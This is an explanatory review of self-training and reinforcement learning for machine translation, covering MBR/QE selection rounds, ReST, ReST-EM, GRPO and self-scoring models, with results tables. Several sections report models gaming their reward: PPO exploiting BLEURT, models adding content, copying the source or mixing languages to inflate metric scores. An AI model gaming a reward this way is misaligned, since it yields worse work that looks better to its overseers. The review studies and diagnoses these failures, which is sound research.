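Finkelstein and colleagues tested on WMT22, which mixes conversation, e-commerce, news and social media. They translated with beam search except when comparing decoding methods. Their main held-out metric was COMET20. They chose each model's checkpoint by its BLEURT score on a separate development set, even for models trained on outputs selected by quality estimation (QE).

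### What one round gained

Every model in this table started from the same base model and had one round of further training.

| Training translations | Source sentences | COMET20 | BLEURT | MetricX-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 57.79 | 76.78 | 80.52 |
| Own beam search output | 30,000 news | 57.08 | 76.14 | 79.99 |
| Own MBR choices | 30,000 news | 58.02 | 77.34 | 80.36 |
| Own QE choices | 30,000 news | 59.63 | 77.24 | 81.25 |
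| Human translations | 30,000 news | 60.95 | 77.49 | 81.53 |
| Own MBR choices | 200,000 web | 59.94 | 77.79 | 81.42 |
| Own QE choices | 200,000 web | 60.49 | 77.57 | 81.43 |
| PaLM-2's QE choices | 200,000 web | 62.34 | 78.21 | 82.22 |
| PaLM-2's MBR choices | 200,000 web | 63.51 | 79.35 | 82.82 |

Among the models trained on their own translations of the 30,000 news sentences, the one trained on MBR choices scored 0.94 COMET20 points above the beam search control, and the one trained on QE choices scored 2.55 points above it. Comparing against the control shows the effect of selection, since further training on a model's own output can itself change the score. It lowered the control's score by 0.71 points here, and in English–Japanese the control's best checkpoint was its starting point.

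The chosen translations in this comparison came from sampling, but the control's did not. Training another model on randomly picked samples would have shown whether sampling alone helped. Wang, Briakou and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *Don't Throw Away Data*, using translations from an external teacher. Training on random samples worked about as well as training on beam search output or human translations, and clearly worse than training on MBR choices, so the benefit most likely comes from how the translations were chosen.

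With only 30,000 sentences, however, MBR training barely helped. The gain of 0.23 on COMET20 was not statistically significant. BLEURT, the utility metric, rose by 0.56 while MetricX-XXL fell by 0.16, which is a weak form of the over-fitting pattern after a single round.

Increasing the source text from 30,000 to 200,000 sentences raised the MBR-trained model's score from 58.02 to 59.94. The comparison is meant to isolate the amount of text, but the kind of text changed too. COMET20 rose by 3.85 points on conversation and 2.72 on social media, but only 0.17 on news. The greater variety of the web text probably caused much of the improvement.

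In a later test, Finkelstein and colleagues separated the effect of the amount of data from that of its kind. They started from the model trained on human translations and used only Common Crawl. Cutting the set from 200,000 sentences to 30,000 lowered COMET20 from 61.49 to 60.06 with MBR-selected translations and from 61.11 to 60.62 with QE-selected ones, so the amount of data matters as well as the kind.

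Replacing the model's own candidates with those of PaLM-2 Bison, for the same 200,000 sentences, added 3.57 points with MBR selection and 1.85 with QE selection. The new candidates brought in outside knowledge, some of it from human translators, because Finkelstein and colleagues had first fine-tuned PaLM-2 on the human translations of the news sentences. After training, the small model nearly matched PaLM-2, scoring 63.51 with beam search against 63.76 for PaLM-2 with MBR decoding.

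MBR selection still helped when the teacher was strong. In runs that started from the model trained on human translations, the small model scored 61.61 after training on PaLM-2's greedy output and 63.62 after training on PaLM-2's MBR output.

Choosing outputs by QE worked better than MBR decoding when the base model was trained on its own outputs, but worse when PaLM-2 was the teacher. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that a weak model's samples are poor substitutes for human references, so comparing candidates with them helps little or even hurts. If so, MBR decoding should become more useful as a model improves, which would favour further rounds. However, the results of their decoding test, described below, are evidence against this.

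Self-training also helped less when the model was already better. Training on the 200,000 web sentences added 2.15 points (MBR) and 2.70 (QE) to the base model's score, but only 0.54 and 0.16 to that of the model trained on human translations, and neither of the smaller gains was significant. But in English–Japanese, where the human data came to just 1,000 sentences, training on QE choices afterwards added another 5.73 points. The gain seems to depend more on how much room the model has left to improve than on how many stages of training came before.

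### What human raters found

Nine professional translators rated five English–German systems using MQM (lower is better).

| System | COMET20 | MQM error score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, beam search | 57.79 | 1.422 |
| Base model, QE reranking | 59.21 | 1.289 |
| Trained on human translations | 60.95 | 1.183 |
| Human translations, then own QE choices | 61.11 | 1.099 |
| Human translations, then PaLM-2's QE choices | 62.35 | 1.085 |

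The translators ranked the systems in the same order as COMET20, which is some reassurance about the metric, but the sizes of the gaps differed. Training the model on its own QE choices improved its error score by 0.084 but changed COMET20 by only 0.16. Using PaLM-2's choices instead raised COMET20 by another 1.24 points but improved the error score by only another 0.014. For QE choices at least, self-training came much closer to the external teacher on the translators' scores than on COMET20.

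The translators did not rate any model trained on MBR choices, or either model from the two-round test.

### The two-round test

For the second round, Finkelstein and colleagues started with the model trained on its own QE-selected translations of the 30,000 news sentences. They used it to generate new candidates for the same sentences, selected among them with MetricX-XXL-QE, and trained on the new selections.

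| Model | COMET20 | MetricX-XXL | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.79 | 80.52 | 76.78 |
| After round 1 | 59.63 | 81.25 | 77.24 |
| After round 2 | 58.06 | 80.48 | 77.19 |

In the second round, the COMET20 score lost 1.57 of the 1.84 points it had gained in the first, and the MetricX-XXL score ended slightly below the base model's. The BLEURT score remained stable, but this is weak evidence because BLEURT was also used to choose the checkpoint. Finkelstein and colleagues report the result without a significance test or an explanation.

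Simple over-fitting to MetricX-XXL-QE, the metric used to choose the training data, doesn't explain this pattern well. MetricX-XXL has the same architecture and was trained on the same human ratings, so over-fitting would be expected to raise its score, or at least hold it steady, while COMET20 fell. Instead, the MetricX-XXL score lost all of its first-round gain. This doesn't rule out over-fitting to something peculiar to the QE version, such as its inability to detect errors that are visible only next to a reference. The two models' MetricX-XXL-QE scores would help to answer that, but Finkelstein and colleagues don't report them.

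Chance may account for part of the fall in COMET20. In a comparison of 30,000 news sentences with 30,000 from Common Crawl, again starting from the model trained on human translations, using news gave a COMET20 score 0.54 higher with MBR choices and 1.22 lower with QE choices. It is hard to see why news would help one method and hurt the other, so differences of about a point may be largely noise. MetricX-XXL differed by only 0.13 and 0.04 in the same comparisons, so its fall of 0.77 in the two-round test is harder to attribute to chance.

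Those four runs also help show whether a small, reused dataset was to blame. All of them used sentences that the model had not seen in its earlier fine-tuning, yet they scored between 59.40 and 60.62 on COMET20, below the starting model's 60.95. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can therefore lower the COMET20 score of a model that has already been fine-tuned once, even when the sentences are new. But MetricX-XXL didn't fall in any of the four runs.

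Reusing the sentences is a plausible cause of the extra damage in the two-round test. If the translations chosen in round two were nearly the same as those from round one, training on them would probably resemble the beam search control. Guttmann and colleagues also reused their sentences, but they had millions of them, and their second rounds did far less harm.

Error reinforcement is possible too, if the rounds spread mistakes that MetricX-XXL-QE overlooked but a metric with a human reference could catch.

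### Choosing again from a trained model

In a separate test, Finkelstein and colleagues applied MBR decoding and QE reranking to models that had already trained on outputs from one or the other. The results show what kind of outputs the trained models would have chosen next. These are the COMET20 scores for the base model and the self-trained ones. The two models trained on 200,000 sentences started from the model trained on human translations.

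| Model | Beam search | MBR decoding | QE reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.79 | 59.35 | 59.21 |
| QE-trained, 30,000 sentences | 59.63 | 60.32 | 60.13 |
| MBR-trained, 30,000 sentences | 58.02 | 55.21 | 60.03 |
| QE-trained, 200,000 sentences | 61.11 | 61.15 | 60.92 |
| MBR-trained, 200,000 sentences | 61.49 | 59.35 | 61.62 |

The second row shows the model that entered the second QE round. Its QE choices beat its beam search output by 0.50 points, compared with 1.42 for the base model, so the gain from selection had shrunk by about two thirds. Loss of diversity would produce this drop, but so would a model making fewer mistakes. The remaining gain was probably smaller still on the 30,000 training sentences, for which the model had already learned an answer.

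A rough calculation suggests that the smaller selection gain does not fully explain the loss in round two. In round one, the beam search control lost 0.71 points, and selection added 2.55 relative to that control. If this benefit shrank in proportion to the selection gain, it would have been about 0.9 points in round two, and the model would have improved by 0.2. Even with no benefit from selection, the model would have lost only 0.71 points, less than half of the 1.57 it actually lost. This assumes that extra training harms an already fine-tuned model no more than it harmed the base model, which may be wrong.

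Loss of diversity is therefore a better explanation for the limited potential benefit of round two than for the decline. Finkelstein and colleagues didn't run a second round on new sentences or measure how varied the candidates were, so their experiment can't separate the effect of losing diversity from the effect of reusing a small dataset.

The results are worse for the MBR-trained model. Before training, MBR decoding scored 1.56 COMET20 points above beam search, but after one round on the small set it scored 2.81 points below. A second MBR round would train on outputs like these, so its training data would be worse, by COMET20, than the model's beam search output. The drop is stronger evidence of a problem because COMET20 is closely related to BLEURT.

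Metric over-fitting is the best explanation here, and it is the one Finkelstein and colleagues give. Loss of diversity doesn't explain the result, because QE reranking could still find translations among the same model's candidates that were 2.01 points better than beam search, while selecting with BLEURT no longer found them.

The figure of 55.21 may be wrong. A single random sample from this model scored 57.69, which would mean that choosing among 256 candidates with BLEURT did worse than choosing at random. That sample was also only 0.33 points below beam search, whereas random samples from the other five fine-tuned models that Finkelstein and colleagues tested this way were 3.7 to 6.1 points below. If the table swapped the two figures, MBR decoding scored 0.33 points below beam search rather than 2.81. Either way it scored lower, as it did after training on the larger set (by 2.14 points)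 and after training on PaLM-2's MBR choices (by 1.32).

These results do not prove that a second MBR round would fail. The outputs selected from the QE-trained model looked slightly better than its ordinary output, yet training on them made the model worse, so the gain from selection on a test set is an imperfect guide to the effect of another training round. Guttmann and colleagues got a small improvement from a second MBR round in Czech–Ukrainian, though they used a different metric and far more sentences.

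The test also suggests a variation that takes little compute, which is to choose outputs with BLEURT in one round and with MetricX-XXL-QE in the next. QE reranking added 2 points after MBR training on the small set, but only 0.13 after MBR training on the larger one. Finkelstein and colleagues didn't try alternating the two metrics, but they did try mixing both kinds of choices within one round, which gave 59.40, slightly less than QE choices alone.

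A later round could at least use less compute. In QE training, choosing from 256 candidates did not produce a better model than choosing from 32, even though the chosen translations kept improving as the number of candidates rose.

### Self-generated and teacher-generated data since 2024

Google researchers have continued to study training on selected translations, but they don't appear to have repeated the direct comparison between a model's own data and an external teacher's. *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset*, from an overlapping team, comes closest to testing self-training on a much stronger model. The team used PaLM-2 Bison to generate 512 candidates for each of about a million English news sentences, and BLEURT to choose among them. Training PaLM-2 on the selected translations raised its English–German COMET22 score from 84.54 to 85.64.

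Training a separate 602-million-parameter model on the same selected translations raised its score from 78.79 to 82.69. The smaller model gained far more because it was learning from a stronger one. PaLM-2's gain is harder to interpret because its baseline was the model before fine-tuning, prompted with five examples. Without a version fine-tuned on PaLM-2's greedy output, there is no way to tell how much of that gain came from selection rather than from fine-tuning itself.

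The researchers also proposed repeating the procedure with the improved PaLM-2, which they thought would "likely yield further incremental improvements" in the dataset. They didn't test this or discuss the earlier decline. A million sentences and a stronger model make it reasonable to expect a better result than in 2023, but the over-fitting seen with BLEURT could still occur.

Wang and colleagues, from Google and the University of Melbourne, compared teachers of different sizes, using English–German source sentences from the same 2009–2019 test sets. A small PaLM-2 model scored 0.7750 on BLEURT after training on MBR-selected translations from a teacher of its own size, 0.7896 with the next size up, and 0.7845 with the largest teacher. A bigger external teacher evidently helps only up to a point. The translations were also selected using BLEURT, so all these scores are probably too high,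 but the bias should be similar for each teacher.

Wang and colleagues also measured diversity by sampling five translations per sentence from each trained model and checking how much the wording overlapped. Models trained on a single MBR choice per sentence produced the most varied output, while those trained on beam search output produced much less varied translations. They were surprised by this and did not explain it. The training data came from an external teacher, so the result may not apply to self-training, but it is evidence against the idea that one round of MBR training must make a model's candidates more alike.

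Google's recent translation models rely on translations from other models. For the company's WMT25 entry, Peter, Juraska and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, on synthetic translations. The Google Translate team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes training Gemma 3 on human translations and on translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team used a QE version of MetricX to choose the Gemini translations from 128 samples per source text. It did not train a version on Gemma's own translations for comparison.

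For each source text, Gemini produced one greedy translation and one random sample, and the team kept the texts where the sample beat the greedy version by the most on MetricX. This method would be useful in a self-training loop because it takes little compute to find the texts with the largest selection gain. It may also favour texts that the metric misjudges, and in a loop that error could build up.

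After a further stage of reinforcement learning that also used MetricX, the largest model's English–German score on that metric improved from 1.63 to 1.19. Professional translators who rated a different test set found no improvement in English–German, giving the new model an MQM score of 2.3 against 2.2 for the original Gemma 3. They rated the new model better in seven of the ten language pairs they assessed. Japanese–English got worse because of mistranslated names.

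Other developers have used on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes the translations and a stronger teacher model supplies a training signal for every token. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 1.8-billion-parameter translation model this way with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, citing research that found this method more effective than training on fixed teacher outputs. In *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student with a 12-billion-parameter teacher roughly matched its baseline, and a 1-billion-parameter student fell slightly short on one of the metrics.

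## Reinforced self-training at DeepMind and later reinforcement learning for translation

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind saw scores rise in a second round, while Finkelstein and colleagues, using a similar metric, found their second round harmful that same year. However, the ReST scores came mainly from the metric used to filter the training data, and human raters gave the best ratings to models from a single round. More recent work often replaces separate rounds with reinforcement learning that updates the translation model after every small batch of its own output.

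### How ReST works

ReST takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, where the reward is the score that training tries to raise. Here the reward is a score from a reference-free (QE) version of MetricX. The procedure goes like this:

1. Train a translation model on human translations in the ordinary way.
2. Grow: sample many translations of every source sentence, add them to the human translations and score them all.
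3. Improve: drop every translation that scores below a threshold, and train the model on the rest.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat step 3 with the same samples, continuing from the latest model at a lower learning rate.
5. Return to step 2 with the improved model.

A round consists of one Grow step and the Improve steps that follow it. Sampling takes the most compute, so several Improve steps share one set of samples. Gulcehre and colleagues drew 100 translations per sentence for IWSLT 2014 (German–English), 25 for WMT 2020 (Chinese–English) and 1,000 for Web Domain, an internal English–Chinese dataset. Their thresholds were 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, and shorter runs skipped the lowest ones.

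Each Improve step trains the model towards this distribution:

$$q_\tau(x, y) \propto \big[(1-\lambda)\,p(x, y) + \lambda\,\pi(x, y)\big] \cdot \mathbb{1}[R(x, y) > \tau]$$

Here p stands for the human translations, π for the model that produced the samples, and λ for the samples' share of the data. R is the reward and τ is the threshold. The last factor is 1 for a translation whose reward is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. If the threshold exceeds the model's average reward, the surviving samples score better than its usual output, which is another form of the selection gain.

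The human translations have to pass the same filter. Gulcehre and colleagues kept them in the mixture to stop the model from drifting, but with 100 samples for every human translation, they made up only about 1% of the IWSLT data before filtering, and about 0.1% of the Web Domain data. Both figures assume that every pair counted equally.

ReST applies the same score threshold to all sentences, so an easy sentence can contribute dozens of translations and a hard one none, whereas MBR selection keeps one candidate for every sentence. Raising the threshold probably increases the share of easy sentences in the training data. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried keeping the top-scoring share of each sentence's candidates instead, which gave similar results. Keeping less than the top tenth added little.

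Like QE reranking, ReST relies on the metric alone to reject bad candidates, and this metric had known faults. For example, the reward sometimes rose when a translation repeated the whole sentence.

### Rewards over two Grow steps

These are the average rewards on IWSLT 2014, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised (human translations only) | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
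| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO) | 71.6 |

Training on unfiltered samples added 1.0 point, and filtering added another 5.9. So most of the first round's gain came from selection, as in Finkelstein and colleagues' comparison with unselected beam search output.

The second Grow step added 5.3 points on IWSLT but only 0.8 on Web Domain. The IWSLT model was a small Transformer trained on about 160,000 sentences, so it had much room to improve. The Web Domain model was much larger and had already trained on a very large corpus. The size of the Web Domain dataset implies that both Grow steps used the same 3,000 or so source sentences. Guttmann and colleagues' English–German model, which also started strong and reused its source sentences, gained almost nothing from a second round.

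All these rewards come from the metric used to filter the data and choose the checkpoints, so they don't contradict Finkelstein and colleagues' result, in which scores fell on two metrics that weren't used to filter the data. The score on the filtering metric may well have risen in that study too. For ReST, the only held-out score Gulcehre and colleagues mention is BLEU, which did not change.

Scores also seem to have been approaching the metric's upper limit. After three Improve steps, picking the highest-scoring of 200 samples reached the maximum possible reward, above the score of the human reference translations. The metric can't be used to rank translations that all receive the maximum score. But the trained models evidently had not lost all diversity, because they still gained from choosing among samples.

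PPO, the online method in the table, keeps sampling from the model as it changes. It lowered BLEU by nearly 8 points, which Gulcehre and colleagues see as a sign of possible reward hacking, where a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the reward. This interpretation is uncertain because the reward rose by only 0.7 points, and successful hacking should have raised it more. They add in a footnote that PPO quickly learned to exploit the weaknesses of BLEURT and BLEU, which made the translations worse, but they give no figures.

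### Human raters favoured one Grow step

The raters saw a source sentence with two translations, one from the supervised model and one from a ReST model, and scored each translation from 0 to 6. Every ReST variant scored significantly higher than the supervised model, but the variants ranked differently by human rating than by reward. Human ratings were highest with one Grow step, although a second Grow step raised the reward further.

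This is the most direct evidence from human evaluation on a second round of training on selected translations, and it is consistent with over-fitting to the metric. It shows that the extra reward didn't correspond to better translations, but not that the second round ruined the model.

Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the metric became less reliable as the model's translations became less like those the metric was trained on. Those were mostly good translations. The metric's scores varied widely for translations that the raters scored 3 or lower, so some bad ones could easily have passed the filter.

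One variant's training objective penalized moving away from the supervised model. Human raters scored this variant highly, even though plain training on the filtered translations gave higher rewards. This is some evidence for limiting how far the model moves, but the two objectives differed in other ways too. Gulcehre and colleagues also proposed fine-tuning the metric between Grow steps on human ratings of the newest model's output, but left this for future work.

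### ReST-EM, where a program can check the answers

Repeated self-training has much less room to over-fit a metric in mathematics and coding, because a program can check whether an answer is right. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested it on both with a simplified method called ReST-EM. PaLM 2 models generated 32 solutions to each of 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 coding problems from APPS. The reward was 1 if the final answer was correct or the program passed its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training used only correct model-generated solutions, with at most ten per problem so that easy problems didn't dominate.

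On MATH, the larger model reached 41% in the second round and 41.9% in the third. A single round with three times as many solutions reached only 40.3%, so the later rounds did more than supply extra data. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made the model worse.

Singh and colleagues attribute the decline on APPS to over-fitting on a small set of problems. APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH, and scores on the training problems kept rising linearly while scores on new problems did not. A second round can therefore do harm even when the reward is nearly free of error. Finkelstein and colleagues' second round of translation training, on 30,000 reused sentences, could have failed in the same way.

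Each round of ReST-EM restarts from the base model and trains it on the newest solutions. Singh and colleagues chose this to limit drift from the base model and over-fitting to one task. When they instead continued from the previous round's model, as ReST does, the results on APPS were similar, but the model did substantially worse on HumanEval, a coding test that wasn't part of training. Restarting seems to protect general ability more than it helps with the trained task. None of the translation experiments with a second round restarted from the base model.

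The trained model also kept much of its diversity. Singh and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem and took the most common one, which is a simple form of MBR decoding. With this voting, the trained model scored 48.82% on MATH and the base model scored 44.02%. The reported gains from training imply that the base model scored about 35.6% with single answers, so voting added roughly 8.5 points before training and 7 points after three rounds. A fourth round could therefore still have benefited from selecting answers this way.

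### From rounds to continuous updates

Most of the recent work on reinforcement learning for translation uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model samples a group of candidate translations for a sentence, a metric scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. Training then moves on to the next batch, so each update is in effect a very small round. Unlike self-training, GRPO also learns from the worse candidates, as does preference training on MBR choices.

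The strength of the push on candidate i depends on how its reward compares with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \varepsilon}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. Many versions also include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The penalty helps keep the model close to its starting point, similar to restarting from the base model, but acts throughout training.

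### A model that scores its own translations

In *SSR-Zero*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues at Tencent (2025) trained a translation model without an outside metric. The model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, translates a sentence 16 times, then uses a second prompt to score each translation from 0 to 100, and these scores are the reward. The training data was 13,130 English and Chinese sentences without translations.

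The main risk is reinforcing errors, because a model that fails to detect an error in a translation may also score that translation highly. Yang and colleagues found both good and bad judgements. The model detected a mistranslated name and gave the translation 70, but it gave 100 to an awkward sentence and took 20 points off a correct one for a nonexistent error.

Their held-out metrics were the largest versions of CometKiwi and XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET. The table shows the average of the two metrics' scores over three test sets.

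| Source of the reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.97 | 75.29 |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 86.75 | 83.96 |
| The model itself | 87.37 | 86.39 |
| CometKiwi | 87.90 | 86.75 |
| The model itself and COMET | 88.00 | 87.19 |

These gains are much larger than those from MBR self-training, but much of the gain probably came from learning how to respond to a translation request, since the starting model had no training in following instructions. With one example translation in its prompt and no further training, the starting model's XCOMET score rose from 79.52 to 89.39 for Chinese to English, three quarters of the way to the trained model's 92.64. For English to Chinese, one example closed about half the gap.

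Scoring with the model itself worked better than scoring with a frozen copy of the starting model. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model got better at scoring as it got better at translating. It may also simply have learned to give its scores in the required format.

The last row of the table doesn't show that self-assigned rewards add anything to COMET. The paper lists a model trained with COMET alone, but all twelve of its scores are identical to those given for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they are probably a copying error.

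In the training curves, Chinese-to-English quality levelled off after about 200 updates. English-to-Chinese quality peaked at about 300 and then fell, because the model had started to put quotation marks around its translations. This is a harmless but clear case of error reinforcement, since the model's own scores didn't stop the error from spreading. With COMET added to the reward, the problem didn't appear and the scores kept improving.

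Yang and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero because that gave better results. They used two other safeguards, a reward for the correct output format and an instruction to score translations zero if they were in the wrong language or contained irrelevant additions.

Two bilingual annotators rated 200 translations in each direction on a scale from 0 to 100. For English to Chinese, the trained model scored 85.65 and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.90. For Chinese to English, the scores were 91.05 and 89.69. These differences are only about 0.15 and 0.10 standard deviations, and Yang and colleagues report no significance test. The comparison also gives little evidence about late training, because the annotators didn't rate models from different points in training.

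### Collapse when the rewards become too similar

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, applied GRPO to an encoder–decoder model, the type that Guttmann and colleagues used. They started from the 600-million- and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of NLLB-200, a model for about 200 languages. The reward was the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE, the latter measuring how close a translation is in meaning to its source. For 13 target languages, they trained on about 1,000 English sentences for roughly 3,000 updates, with 12 candidates per sentence.

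The main held-out metric was chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. At the best checkpoint, it rose for every language and both model sizes, with gains ranging from 0.08 points for Arabic to 5.03 for Traditional Chinese. COMET22 did not always rise as well. For Yoruba, the larger model gained 0.12 points on chrF++ but lost 0.006 on COMET22, which Garcia-Estrada and colleagues take as a hint of reward hacking.

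Longer training was much riskier. In a second experiment with 10,000 updates, the smaller Tibetan model first gained 2.47 chrF++ over its baseline of 23.37. Its score then fell below 2.0, meaning its output was essentially useless.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute the collapse to how GRPO scales its updates. If a group has two candidates with rewards of 0.60 and 0.80, their values of A are about −1 and +1. If the rewards are 0.700 and 0.702, the difference is a hundred times smaller, but with their constant of 0.0001 the values are still about −0.9 and +0.9. When all the candidates score nearly the same, GRPO's updates therefore stay large even though the differences may be noise. Loss of diversity can wreck a model trained this way, whereas it should only cause a plateau in MBR self-training.

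The quality of the reward probably mattered too. In a test on translations of known quality, CometKiwi's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with quality for Tibetan, compared with more than 0.8 for every other language. Half of the Tibetan reward was therefore close to noise from the start. Yoruba had the next weakest correlation, and in a run with Spanish source sentences it ended 3.43 chrF++ below its baseline, even on the shorter schedule. That pattern suggests that training also raised the reward by exploiting faults in the metric. The final rewards would help to separate the explanations, but Garcia-Estrada and colleagues don't report them.

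Keeping the best checkpoint undid the collapses in Tibetan and Yoruba, and turned Yoruba's loss into a gain of 0.11. A stronger KL penalty made little difference to the best scores for Basque and Traditional Chinese, but this doesn't show whether it would have prevented the collapses in Tibetan and Yoruba.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones. This seems to have protected the model's other languages. In 39 tests on French, Hindi and Russian, the largest loss was 0.16 chrF++.

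Human preferences were less encouraging than the metrics. For each of four languages, one annotator compared 50 pairs of translations without knowing which model had produced each one.

| Language | chrF++ gain | Preferred trained model | Preferred original | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 3.94 | 68% | 8% | 24% |
| Bengali | 1.98 | 20% | 31% | 49% |
| Turkish | 0.91 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
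| Polish | 0.41 | 35% | 41% | 24% |

Only the preference for Traditional Chinese was significant, and there the original model had a known tendency to confuse the traditional and simplified scripts. The sample is too small to rule out modest improvements in the other languages. Still, TranslateGemma's reinforcement learning stage had a similar result in English–German, where MetricX scores improved but human ratings did not.

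### Repairing the reward

The Chinese video company Bilibili tried something close to the remedy that Gulcehre and colleagues had proposed for ReST. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) first trained a reward model for video subtitles to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of the 7-billion-parameter model they wanted to improve. The reward model reached 99.5% accuracy. But when they used the reward model for GRPO, the reward kept rising while the quality gap to GPT-4o's translations, as scored by GPT-4o, first narrowed and then widened. The trained model had learned to add content that wasn't in the source, and it ended up worse than a model simply trained on GPT-4o's translations of the same text.

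Li and colleagues concluded that the reward model could detect only the starting model's mistakes, not new ones. Their method therefore alternates between training the reward model and training the translation model. Each round, the reward model learns to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from the translation model's latest output and some output from earlier rounds. Training the reward model on this task alone was unstable, so they also trained it to predict BLEU. They report better translations than their baselines produced. But the method used GPT-4o as an external teacher to supply stronger translations, so the result doesn't show that a model can correct its own reward.

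*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, kept the metric fixed and added checks for the errors it misses. In one example where the target language was Chinese, MetricX scored a Korean translation at −2.36 and a Chinese translation with invented additions at −2.05, on a scale where 0 is perfect. The model's ordinary Chinese output, which gave the translation twice, scored −2.91. MetricX even gave a perfect score to an exact copy of the source, and in some languages models trained on such metrics learned to repeat the source sentence. Müller and Sennrich's test with copied sentences showed that MBR decoding has some protection against this error.

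The Korean translation's XCOMET score of 97.90 out of 100 casts doubt on one of the SSR-Zero results. After training on Kazakh, the SSR-Zero model's XCOMET score rose from 10.25 to 59.06 for translating into Kazakh, but only from 26.18 to 30.81 for translating out of it. The 7-billion-parameter model may have learned to write Kazakh that quickly, or it may have drifted into a related or better-known language. Yang and colleagues do not report checking the output language.

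Liu and colleagues gave any translation in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25. For other translations, they added up to 20 points to the MetricX score based on how completely the words of the source and translation matched in meaning, so both omissions and additions lowered the reward. They also used a small KL penalty. In evaluation, they again gave output in the wrong language the minimum score, so that this failure would show up in the held-out metrics. Their best model clearly outperformed LLaMAX, a strong open multilingual model, across 1,414 language directions.

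The word-matching term could also lead to translations that mixed two languages, because words copied from the source match perfectly. The first language detector often missed these translations, so Liu and colleagues had to add a second detector to find the copied passages and remove them before scoring.

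## Three rounds of MBR self-training for a model that marks translation errors

In *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, Boxuan Lyu, Haiyue Song and Zhi Qu measured how diverse the candidates were in each round, which the Czech–Ukrainian and English–German experiments did not. Their model marks errors in existing translations instead of translating, but the self-training loop is the same. They ran three rounds with each of three training methods. The score they used for selection never fell from one round to the next, while the model's ability to rank translations improved in some rounds and got worse in others. They attribute the stall in the third round to falling diversity, but their figures only partly support this.

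### How the model chooses among annotations

The model reads a source sentence and its translation, lists the stretches of text that contain errors, and labels each error major or minor. Lyu, Song and Qu started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model with 30 billion parameters. They trained it on about 200,000 translations from the WMT evaluations of 2020 to 2023, without the human annotations. In each round, the current model produced 256 candidate annotations per translation, about 52 million per round, and MBR decoding chose one for each translation. All three rounds used the same translations.

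To keep the candidates varied, they sampled at a high temperature, a setting that makes less probable tokens come up more often.

The utility metric was SoftF1, which Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, had designed for this task. It gives each character of the translation a value of 1 inside a major error, 0.5 inside a minor one and 0 elsewhere. If v_a and v_b are the resulting lists of values for two annotations, and L is the length of the translation in characters, then

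$$P = 1 - \frac{\lVert v_a - v_b \rVert_1}{L + \lVert v_a \rVert_1}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{\lVert v_a - v_b \rVert_1}{L + \lVert v_b \rVert_1}, \qquad \text{SoftF1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute values. Suppose a translation has 40 characters, and one annotation marks a four-character word as a major error while the other marks nothing. Then P is 0.909, R is 0.900, and SoftF1 is about 0.90. The older F1 measure gives this pair 0, however small the marked error. SoftF1 avoids this sudden drop to 0, but its scores are mostly near the top of the scale, so a difference of 0.02 is larger than it looks.

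Supervised fine-tuning, the first of the three training methods, raises the probability of the chosen annotation. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pairs the candidates with the highest and lowest MBR scores and makes the higher-scoring one more probable relative to the other, using a frozen copy of the model as the baseline. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) uses the same two candidates but treats each separately, as a desirable or an undesirable example.

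The methods also differ when all 256 candidates are the same. DPO then has no pair to learn from and skips the translation, while supervised fine-tuning and KTO still train on that answer.

### What changed in each round

Lyu, Song and Qu tested the models on human MQM annotations from WMT24 in three language directions. System-level accuracy measures how well the model ranks translation systems by the average score it gives their sentences. Sentence-level accuracy compares individual translations and gives credit for the right order or a correctly predicted tie. A calibration step sets how small a difference in score counts as a tie. According to *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), random scores would get 0.33 on sentence-level accuracy.

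| Model | System-level accuracy | Sentence-level accuracy | SoftF1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.851 | 0.518 | 0.874 | 0.396 |
| Fine-tuned on human annotations | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.915 | 0.454 |
| Supervised, round 1 | 0.851 | 0.578 | 0.920 | 0.497 |
| Supervised, round 2 | 0.862 | 0.564 | 0.939 | 0.560 |
| Supervised, round 3 | 0.857 | 0.530 | 0.939 | 0.577 |
| DPO, round 1 | 0.843 | 0.569 | 0.928 | 0.528 |
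| DPO, round 2 | 0.860 | 0.571 | 0.932 | 0.539 |
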